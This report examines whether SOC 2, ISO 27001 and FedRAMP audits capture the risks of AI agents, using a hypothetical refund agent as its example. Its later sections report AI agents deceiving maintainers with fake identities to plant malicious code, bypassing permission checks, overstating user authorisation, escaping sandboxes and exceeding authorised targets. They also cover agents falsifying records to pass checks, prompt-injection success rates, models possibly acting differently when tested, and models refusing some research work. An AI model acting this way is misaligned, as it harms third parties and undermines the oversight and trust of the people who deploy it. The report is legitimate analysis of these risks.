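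Providers also have duties under FedRAMP between assessments. The 2026 rules require them to submit quarterly reports and give notice of significant changes, and cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP now calls this work "ongoing certification" because the old name, "continuous monitoring", had come to mean little more than scanning for known software flaws. A provider that neglects these duties loses its status. Providers used to file plans for fixing each weakness, but FedRAMP concluded that they mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for a long time. It replaced the plans with an open list where agencies can see all the weaknesses a provider has accepted. Prompt injection would belong on that list if the refund agent's seller counted it as a weakness.

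### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP announced a new certification route, 20x, in March 2025 and ran it as a pilot until the summer of 2026. It opened 20x to applicants for Class A on August 3, 2026, and for Classes B and C on August 31, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will take no new applications for the older Rev5 route after June 11, 2027, so most new AI services will come through 20x. Existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

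Under 20x, providers show that they meet key security indicators, which are short statements of a result. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has more than forty of them, in groups such as change management, identity and access, incident response, recovery and supply chain risk. One indicator, for example, requires that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". The provider decides how to achieve the result and has to keep proving that it does. Almost every indicator lists related controls from the older SP 800-53 catalogue.

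The evidence comes largely from automated checks. A Class C provider must have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator and supply at least six months of results. Class D requires four methods and 18 months. A new applicant without enough history can still apply if it has the checks running and commits to keeping the records. In Class B, one automated method is recommended but not required.

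These rules would suit some of the refund agent's controls well. To show that the agent can reach only one shop's orders, the seller could run two scripts every day. One would read the permission settings of the agent's account, and the other would use the account to request a different shop's orders and confirm that the system refuses. A third daily script could test the refund cap by requesting a refund of $101. After six months, the shop's owner would have about 180 results for each check, whereas a SOC 2 auditor might have tested the cap once and checked a sample of 25 access changes.

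Whether the agent refunds the right people is harder to fit under these indicators. Another indicator requires automated testing of changes as the provider releases them. But no group of indicators covers the behaviour of AI models, so the seller chooses which tests to run, as in a SOC 2 audit.

FedRAMP also publishes supplier details that SOC 2 reports often leave unclear. Since November 2, 2026, each product's Marketplace page has had a tab for third-party resources within the scope of the assessment, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). The tab shows which resources are FedRAMP Certified and what each is used for. If the refund agent's seller used an outside model service, an agency could check there whether that service was FedRAMP Certified.

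### The priority route for AI services

To get the priority that began in August 2025, a conversational AI service had to meet five conditions, which FedRAMP (2025) set out:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access;
- separation of customers' data, including a guarantee that nothing a model learned from it would leave the customer's environment without permission;
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
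- availability through the GSA's purchasing schedule;
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The second condition addresses the risk, particular to AI, that a model trained on one customer's data might reveal it to another. None of the five conditions covers wrong answers, prompt injection or harmful actions. FedRAMP chose services for this queue based on their readiness and existing demand from agencies.

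The services also needed no sponsor. Under the traditional route, an agency had to back a product before it could enter the process. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said 20x would remove that requirement. At the end of 2025, the GSA expected to complete the first three prioritised authorizations, all at the Low level, in January 2026, but in June FedRAMP's page on the priority route still listed only ChatGPT Enterprise. Any provider can now apply through 20x without a sponsor, so the priority route probably matters less than it did.

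### Which AI services have FedRAMP status?

Perplexity became the first company to get a full 20x certification at Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). By early November there were also seven Class A certifications under the full rules. The pilot had certified ChatGPT at Class C and Google's Gemini for Government at Class B, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. No product had a 20x certification at Class D, so services at the High level had come through Rev5.

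| Service | Level | Route | What agencies can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Class C (Moderate) | 20x pilot | Main GPT models, web chat, Codex in the desktop app, searches of stored web pages |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Class C (Moderate) | Full 20x | Live web search, answers with cited sources |
| Gemini for Government | Class B (Low) | 20x pilot | Google's AI assistant |
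| Claude for Government | Class D (High) | Rev5 | Current Claude models |
| Claude in Amazon's and Google's government clouds | Class D (High) | Rev5, through the cloud provider | Claude's API and Claude Code |

The government version of a product can have fewer features than the commercial one. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version has only ordinary chat, and the API lacks OpenAI's specialised image and speech models. The desktop app includes Codex, plug-ins and automations, so agents are in scope. OpenAI says agencies can read the exact scope of the assessment and the list of supported features in its Trust Portal.

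An agent's FedRAMP class reveals little about its exposure to attack, so an agency worried about prompt injection would learn more from the feature list. ChatGPT's FedRAMP version and Perplexity's certified service are both in Class C, but ChatGPT's version searches pages that OpenAI has already stored, while Perplexity's searches the live web. Stored pages can contain planted instructions too, but an attacker who alters a live page can reach the model sooner.

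Models also change inside a service that is already authorized. In April 2026, OpenAI offered agencies GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the company added the GPT-5.6 models to the same FedRAMP-authorized product in August, weeks after one of them had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. This shows that a service's authorization can be quite separate from its models' record, though it doesn't show that the government service was insecure.

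Anthropic handles updates similarly, and says its government application gets its "latest commercial model releases". By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* announced in 2025 an approval in Amazon's government cloud for two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Naming the model makes it easier for an agency to match the approval to any tests of that model, but it also leaves agencies on older models until the next approval. Anthropic has also begun a 20x application, which FedRAMP listed as not yet certified.

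Public data don't show how widely agencies use these services. FedRAMP's listing for ChatGPT shows one agency authorization. Yet Will reported that FedRAMP has described its pilot products as already in wide use across government, while admitting that it lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is working on control overlays that would apply SP 800-53 to AI systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and extra guidance, adapted from a baseline. An overlay leaves the SP 800-53 catalogue in place, identifies the controls that matter for a particular kind of system, and explains how to apply them.

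NIST proposed the series in August 2025 for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It says multi-agent systems can make autonomous decisions and act together "with limited human supervision". In October 2026 NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order under which federal bodies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the page is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The new name doesn't mean the overlays now cover a more powerful kind of AI.

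NIST has not yet published its controls for AI agents, but an agent overlay could settle several questions that the general controls leave open. It could, for example, give guidance on which tools an agent may call under least privilege and when a person must approve an action. It could also extend input validation to instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and change control to new models and edited prompts. The stated aim of the series is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which clearly includes preventing an agent from leaking records. It is less certain that the overlays will address an agent that keeps its data safe but gives bad refunds.

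The agent volume is also the last of five publications that NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out in January 2026. The first two are an overview and a volume on predictive AI. NIST intended to release drafts of both by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. When it updated the project's page on October 20, the only overlay text available was still January's annotated outline for predictive AI.

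FedRAMP doesn't require the overlays. Its certification rules list SP 800-53 controls for each class and include no AI overlay, and it couldn't yet require one for agents because none is finished. FedRAMP will close Rev5, the route based on lists of controls, to new applicants in June 2027, perhaps before the agent volume is final. The overlays could still enter 20x through the controls that FedRAMP links to each indicator, or FedRAMP could write new indicators for agents. Meanwhile, agencies can ask for additional security when they make their own decisions.

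### ISO 27001 and FedRAMP compared

| | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP Rev5 | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on controls | The company, from its own risk assessment | FedRAMP sets a minimum list, and the provider fills in many details | FedRAMP sets results, and the provider chooses how to reach them |
| Technical testing | No compulsory penetration test | Penetration tests, with red team exercises in Classes C and D | Repeated automated checks, at least two per indicator in Class C |
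| Between full assessments | A surveillance audit each year | Quarterly reports, notices of incidents and significant changes, a yearly assessment | The same, with a running record of check results in Class C |

FedRAMP is more prescriptive than ISO 27001, but less so than it used to be. Controls in SP 800-53 often leave values blank, such as how often a company must review its accounts. FedRAMP used to set most of these values but now leaves most of them to the provider, because fixed values pushed companies towards building separate government versions of their products, and FedRAMP wants them to offer the government their ordinary commercial ones. This flexibility helps if the provider of an AI agent knows more about its risks than the people who set the old values, but it also lets a careless provider choose weak ones.

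The gap is wider in technical testing. Annex A of ISO 27001 includes security testing (A.8.29) and handling technical vulnerabilities (A.8.8), but a company can meet both without a penetration test, and its auditor doesn't have to attack its systems. FedRAMP's assessors have to establish that measures work on the live service. A FedRAMP assessment at Class C should therefore provide stronger evidence than an ISO 27001 certificate for the claim that no refund can exceed $100.

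Monitoring makes the most difference when the model changes. If the refund agent's model provider releases a new version a month after the ISO 27001 auditor's visit, the auditor may not return for eleven months, and may not examine that change even then. Under 20x, the seller has to log changes to its service and run automated tests on them, so it could have results the same day. If those tests include 500 fraudulent emails, the seller will quickly find out whether the new model is easier to fool, but if they cover only logins and permissions, the service can pass them all even though the agent has started paying fraudsters.

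## Which failures of an AI agent can a clean security audit miss?

A clean audit is good evidence that an agent's seller has avoided ordinary security faults, such as leaving a former employee's account open. It is weaker evidence that the agent will resist instructions attackers plant in what it reads, that it will avoid mistakes, or that the model won't choose harmful actions. The refund agent could lose a shop's money through any of these failures, and in some cases an auditor could examine the refund that went wrong and find nothing to report.

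### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Example | How far SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security fault | The programmer who left in March can still open customer records | All three cover this directly |
| Attack through what the agent reads | A customer's email falsely claims that a manager approved a refund, and the agent pays | Partly, if the seller lists the risk or a defence against it, or if a FedRAMP assessor applies a general control to it |
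| Honest error | The agent confuses two orders and refunds the wrong customer | SOC 2 can cover it if the seller includes processing integrity and promises correct refunds; the other two are mostly about keeping information secure |
| Harmful action the model chooses | The refund tool pays only for orders marked "returned", so the agent marks an unreturned order that way to settle a complaint | None of them examines the model's choices, though limits on access may block the action |

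Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A clearer return policy may prevent honest errors, but it won't stop a fraudster. It also won't stop an agent that marks unreturned orders as returned, because that agent hasn't misunderstood the policy. It was told to settle complaints, and it alters the record to get past a check that would prevent it from doing so.

### A harmful action chosen by a model

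The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw a model choose harmful actions during a test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that its staff gave to agents on a simulated network, using seven different models. In 10 runs, an agent acted outside the task against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

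Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers put on their public models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

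Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). These rates come from a hard hacking exercise, so they can't be applied to an agent that answers customers' emails.

AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

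This makes it hard to separate an honest error from a harmful choice, since a model can reason its way into a convenient mistake. It also shows a limit of inquiry, the audit method of asking questions. An auditor who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable might well have received the right answer but learned little about what the model would do.

### Controls that help whatever the cause

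Ordinary security controls did much to limit the damage in AISI's test. AISI's general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A human reviewer had caught the malicious code. But the controls were slow. The unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, and the monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

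In its follow-up, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm from the models inside them "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Sellers of agents can apply the same principle. Suppose the refund tool's code stops all automatic refunds once a shop reaches 80 in a day, twice its usual 40. At $100 each, the shop can lose at most $8,000 in a day, whether the cause is a stolen password, a planted email, a misread policy or a model that uses refunds as a quick way to settle complaints.

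Least privilege works the same way. An agent that can read the order records but not edit them can't mark an order as returned. Logs let the seller find the bad refunds and perhaps recover some of the money, though they don't prevent any. All three audits can examine such controls, and the auditor doesn't need to understand AI models to test a limit of 80. A clean audit can therefore be a reason to expect smaller losses from failures the auditor never looked for.

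### A refund that every rule allows

A customer buys a lamp for $90, keeps it, and emails the shop to say it arrived broken. The customer adds that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent opens the email and looks up the order, as its account permits. The model treats the customer's claim as a real approval and calls the refund tool. The amount is under the $100 limit and the refund is only the shop's 41st of the day, which is within the daily limit, so the tool issues the refund. The log records the order number, the amount, the time and the agent's account.

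If a SOC 2 auditor sampled this refund, they would find a real order, an authorized account, an amount under the limit and a complete log entry, so they would report no exception. The seller did everything its controls required, but the shop still paid $90 to someone it owed nothing. An audit can miss this kind of failure for five reasons.

### Audits test controls, not behaviour

Whether the agent believed a lying customer is a question the auditor needn't ask unless one of the seller's controls depends on the answer.

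A seller can close some of this gap by adding a behavioural test, such as the one with 500 fraudulent emails, to its controls. But the seller still chooses the emails and the pass mark, and the shop's owner may never see the agent's failure rate.

The two kinds of test also differ in their sampling arithmetic. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that 25 randomly chosen cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)^25, which is 5% when *p* is about 11%. An auditor who finds no exceptions in 25 items can therefore be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 11%. If the seller made only 180 access changes in the year, the bound is slightly tighter because the sample is a noticeable share of the total, but at the same confidence level up to 18 changes could still be faulty.

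If the seller runs its agent 5,000 times on test emails and sees no failures, the same formula, with 5,000 in place of 25, gives an upper bound of about 0.06%. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day for all its shops combined, it could still average up to six failures a day, which would cost $600 if each were a full $100 refund.

The 25 items measure how often the seller's staff failed to carry out a control, while the 5,000 runs measure how often the agent did the wrong thing. An exception rate of 11% in access tickets doesn't mean that 11% of refunds are wrong, and the agent could issue any number of wrong refunds even if every ticket were perfect. The larger sample can't replace the smaller one either, because the runs don't show whether the departed programmer still has a password.

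The bound of 0.06% also holds only for cases like those in the test, and only if the runs are independent. If the seller ran each of 500 emails ten times, the repeated runs reveal much less about new emails than about those 500, so the bound for new emails is closer to 0.6%. Even that bound may not hold against real fraudsters, because they don't pick emails at random but resend the ones that work.

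### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

Access rules usually depend on which account is asking, which tool it wants and how much money is involved. They can't be used to determine whether the lamp really arrived broken. In AISI's test, too, the agents had permission to use the internet, which AISI had given them so they could download tools. The agent used that access to target real people. AISI stresses that no model escaped from its sealed test environment. A reviewer checking the permissions beforehand would have found that AISI had approved the access for a sensible reason.

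The seller can narrow its rules so that they forbid more of the wrong actions. For example, the refund tool could block payment until the courier has scanned the returned parcel. The refund then depends on a record that the customer can't write, and an auditor can test the rule like any other. This is probably the strongest defence against the planted email, and it doesn't require a better model.

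It works less well where no such record exists. A shop may not want a broken lamp back, so there is no parcel to scan. The agent's seller could send those cases to a person for approval. If 10 of the 40 daily refunds need approval, somebody at the shop has to decide all 10, and the agent saves less work than the seller promised.

### The audit may leave out the model provider

The model that acted on the email probably belongs to another company, and the seller's audit may exclude that company. A shop owner who also reads that company's SOC 2 report may still not know how often the model follows planted instructions.

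Owners can learn far more about a model's behaviour from its system card than from a SOC 2 report. The leading developers publish a system card with each major model, a long document describing the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has separate results for prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing.

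A system card doesn't replace testing the product, though. Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) includes safety instructions. The refund agent has a different prompt, tools and job, so it may do better or worse than the model did in those tests.

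### The model or its instructions can change during the audit period

A seller whose audit covered all of 2026 could have run its product on several different models during that year. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned to service on July 1 with a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and the one for Fable 5.1 on September 1.

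A newer model isn't necessarily better at the agent's job. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That is the mistake in the lamp refund. A seller that moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 in September might have made its agent easier to fool in this way, even though every control in its SOC 2 report worked as before.

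Prompts also change. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5 and describes new rules on when Claude should use bullet points. A seller can just as easily rewrite an agent's instructions about refunds, and that change could lose someone money.

Sometimes a different model answers in place of the one named. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead. Most of those were science questions, so a refund agent might rarely be affected.

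Good change management deals with much of this, especially if the provider lets the seller keep using a fixed version of the model while testing the new one. The seller has less control when the provider adds or changes filters around a model without changing the model's name. Refusing updates also has a drawback, because newer models are generally harder to attack.

### Logs may not show who or what decided an action

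The log entry for the lamp shows that the agent's account issued a refund, but not whether the customer's sentence, an edit to the prompt or a new version of the model caused it. If a support employee can issue refunds through the same account, the entry doesn't even show that the agent made the decision.

Models can also make logs less reliable. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. If the refund agent filled in an "approved by" field itself, the field would contain only the model's account of who approved the refund.

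The seller could keep better records, storing for each refund the customer's email, the prompt and model versions, every tool call, and the login of anyone who approved it. Full records can be useful when a company looks for past failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, after a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January that the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case of similar severity.

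Few sellers of customer-service software could repeat that search, and storing every email in full creates its own privacy risk. A full transcript may also explain the decision poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications they saw in models' reasoning could make monitoring harder.

### How often planted instructions work

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones, but how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker tries. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and several related models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

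| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
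| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |

In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of such attacks. Opus 5's zero in web browsing is impressive, but it comes from only 129 scenarios. If each scenario is treated as a single independent run, the upper bound on the true attack success rate is about 2.3%, which is no lower than the rate on Gray Swan's test.

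The figures for Opus 4.6 also show why independence matters. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% by their eighth try, but they needed about 200. Some scenarios must have been easy to attack and others very hard. The average doesn't show this difference, and a fraudster who finds one of the easy cases can keep using it.

OpenAI's results also depended on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. A refund agent reads outside content constantly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

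If the 2.0% rate from Gray Swan's test applied to the refund agent, about two in every 100 fraudsters who each tried 15 times would get a refund. The rate may well not apply, since Gray Swan didn't design the test around this agent. But using it as a rough guide, the seller should expect an occasional fraudulent refund and set its limits accordingly.

### How often models take unwanted actions

Rates of unwanted action are harder to interpret because developers measure them in different circumstances. The workarounds that Anthropic caught in its internal use of Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. But an agent may need many completions for one task. If the refund agent used 20 for each of its 10,000 daily tasks, a rate just under 0.01% would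 mean almost 20 workarounds a day. The refund agent's true rate could be far lower, because it has fewer opportunities to misbehave than a model doing engineering work at Anthropic. But Anthropic's figure includes only the workarounds its monitoring caught.

In tests of hacking ability, the rates can be much higher. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", against 0% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket points out that OpenAI's system card also describes independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain public software. Astra therefore had a perfect score in one test and failed seriously in another. OpenAI acknowledged in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra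 System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to break out of closed test environments, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but they disagree on whether later models did better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models noticed the tests, their good results would be a poor guide to how they act in real use.

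In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four somewhat older models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants at an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed instance of sabotage, though two of the models frequently refused some of the work. AISI describes such tests as "still nascent", because the tester has to establish whether a model will misbehave given the chance, which is harder than establishing what it can do. To test the refund agent this way, the seller would have to give the model chances to cheat, such as a complaint it could settle by editing an order record, and count how often it took them.

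## Do certified companies turn out to be safer?

Certified companies are probably safer against common attacks on ordinary computer systems, though the best-known figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. For AI agents, the evidence consists mainly of individual incidents. A proper answer would compare the rate of harm at certified companies with the rate at similar uncertified companies. That is difficult because companies don't always notice or disclose breaches, and because they choose whether to seek a certificate.

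### Insurance claims and share prices

The most impressive figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government. Organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, according to the government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*.

There is good reason to expect certification to make companies somewhat safer. Before the scheme began in 2014, government security experts investigated attacks on several large organisations. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the attackers were capable but didn't use cutting-edge techniques, and one or more of five technical controls would have stopped them. The five cover firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says outsiders suggested many more controls. The scheme's designers asked whether each would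 make a tangible difference against an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools. They kept to five, knowing that every addition would make certification harder and more expensive.

The size of the effect is unclear. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports 92% fewer claims, while the brochure says companies are 92% less likely to make a claim. These measures differ because a company that makes four claims counts four times in the first but only once in the second. Neither wording identifies the comparison group. If the certified organisations were mostly small consultancies and the comparison group included many online shops, their claims would differ even without the scheme.

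Careful firms may also be more likely to get certified. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, and half are careless and have a 10% chance. 90% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones buy a certificate that doesn't change their security. The 500 certified firms, 450 of them careful, make about 9.5 claims a year, while the 500 uncertified firms, 50 of them careful, make about 45.5. The certified firms make 79% fewer claims because more of them were careful to begin with.

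To get to 92% this way, a careless firm would have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim as a careful one, even if every careful firm certified and no careless firm did. That is a big difference, so the controls themselves may well prevent some of the claims, but the 92% figure isn't enough to tell how many. An insurer could find out by offering free certification to a random half of its uncertified customers and comparing the two halves' claims over the next few years.

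We also can't assume the figure holds for ISO 27001 or SOC 2. Cyber Essentials requires every organisation to have the same five controls against one kind of attack, whereas ISO 27001-certified companies choose their own controls, so their defences may differ widely.

For ISO 27001, researchers have had more success measuring what investors think. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 public announcements by companies that had obtained the certificate. On average, their share prices did better than expected around the announcement, by a statistically significant margin. The gain varied with the company's industry, its size and the date of certification. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, or simply more sales. If most buyers require suppliers to meet such standards, as the ISC2 survey found, a certificate can raise a company's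 value without making its systems any safer.

*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) explains why direct evidence is scarce. Only a small minority of firms calculate the return on their security spending, because the data are limited and depend heavily on judgement.

Companies with an interest in certification sometimes fill the gap with weaker arguments. For example, PECB, a certification body, titled an article *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015*. The article reports 22,349 certified companies in 2013 and 1,623 more in 2014, a total of under 24,000 worldwide and a tiny fraction of all businesses. If 1% of the companies big enough to suffer a record-breaking breach had the certificate, and it gave them no protection, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still include no certified company about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Finding none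 is therefore weak evidence that certification protects companies.

### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

Certified companies can also turn out to be worse than the rest. In the 2000s, American websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display beside their sign-up forms. The Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, offered a competing seal called BBBOnLine. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million of the most popular websites to see whether those with seals were more trustworthy.

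The measurements came from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
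| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This may be because TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail an automatic test in more ways than a page of plain text. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association weakened but remained statistically significant.

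The result for BBBOnLine is less certain. If its seal were unrelated to trustworthiness, about seven of the 287 sites would be expected to be bad, and three or fewer would be bad by chance about 7% of the time. The seal's apparent advantage was also not significant at the usual 5% level in Edelman's regressions.

Edelman attributes the TRUSTe result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people it should exclude. A company with a bad product gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier doesn't look closely, the company pays only the fee, which at TRUSTe was at most $7,999 a year. TRUSTe certified Direct Revenue, whose advertising software reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

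The condition for a useful seal can be written in one line. Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if trustworthy sites are likelier to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

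TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and on complaints from users. Starting in January 2003, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Applicants to BBBOnLine had to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and pass a more detailed evaluation, but the process was slow, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

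Edelman suggests that people may keep trusting a seal like TRUSTe's because they learn slowly and judge it by the companies that had it first. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The figures for the earlier years assume that a site that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so. The 5.4% in the table is for members among the most popular sites.

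TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before being certified. Both claims may be true, but they don't rebut the study, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail.

Better reasons for caution are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A shop owner could make the same mistake with the refund agent by reading a SOC 2 report on access to data as evidence that the agent pays the right customers.

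SOC 2 has some protection against TRUSTe's problem, since an accountant has to gather evidence and sign an opinion. But when most buyers demand a report, careless sellers will get one too. Suppose half of all sellers are careful, and 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones have a report. A buyer who sees a report should raise the probability that the seller is careful from 50% to only 51%. A missing report is stronger evidence, since it lowers the probability to 33%. If stricter auditors let only 30% of careless sellers through, a report would raise the probability to 76%. How much a buyer can learn from a report therefore depends heavily on how often auditors turn careless sellers away.

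### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

In February 2026, some leading SOC 2 auditors warned in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, that parts of their own market had become too lenient. Several of these auditors belong to the AICPA's working group on SOC 2. They were worried about companies that sell software for preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Dozens of these vendors now exist, and some promise results in weeks or even hours.

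The software can make an audit better by letting the auditor pull records directly from the client's systems instead of collecting screenshots. But most vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the opinion, so they refer customers to firms that can, often small ones and sometimes ones with overseas operations. Some of these firms suggest in their marketing that they issue thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten examiners signed 2,000 reports in a year of 230 working days, each report would get just over one day of one examiner's time. In that day, the examiner would have to understand the system, choose samples, test dozens of controls and write up the results.

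Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, described reports from such firms as "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". A company can satisfy a contract with a report like that and still not know its weaknesses.

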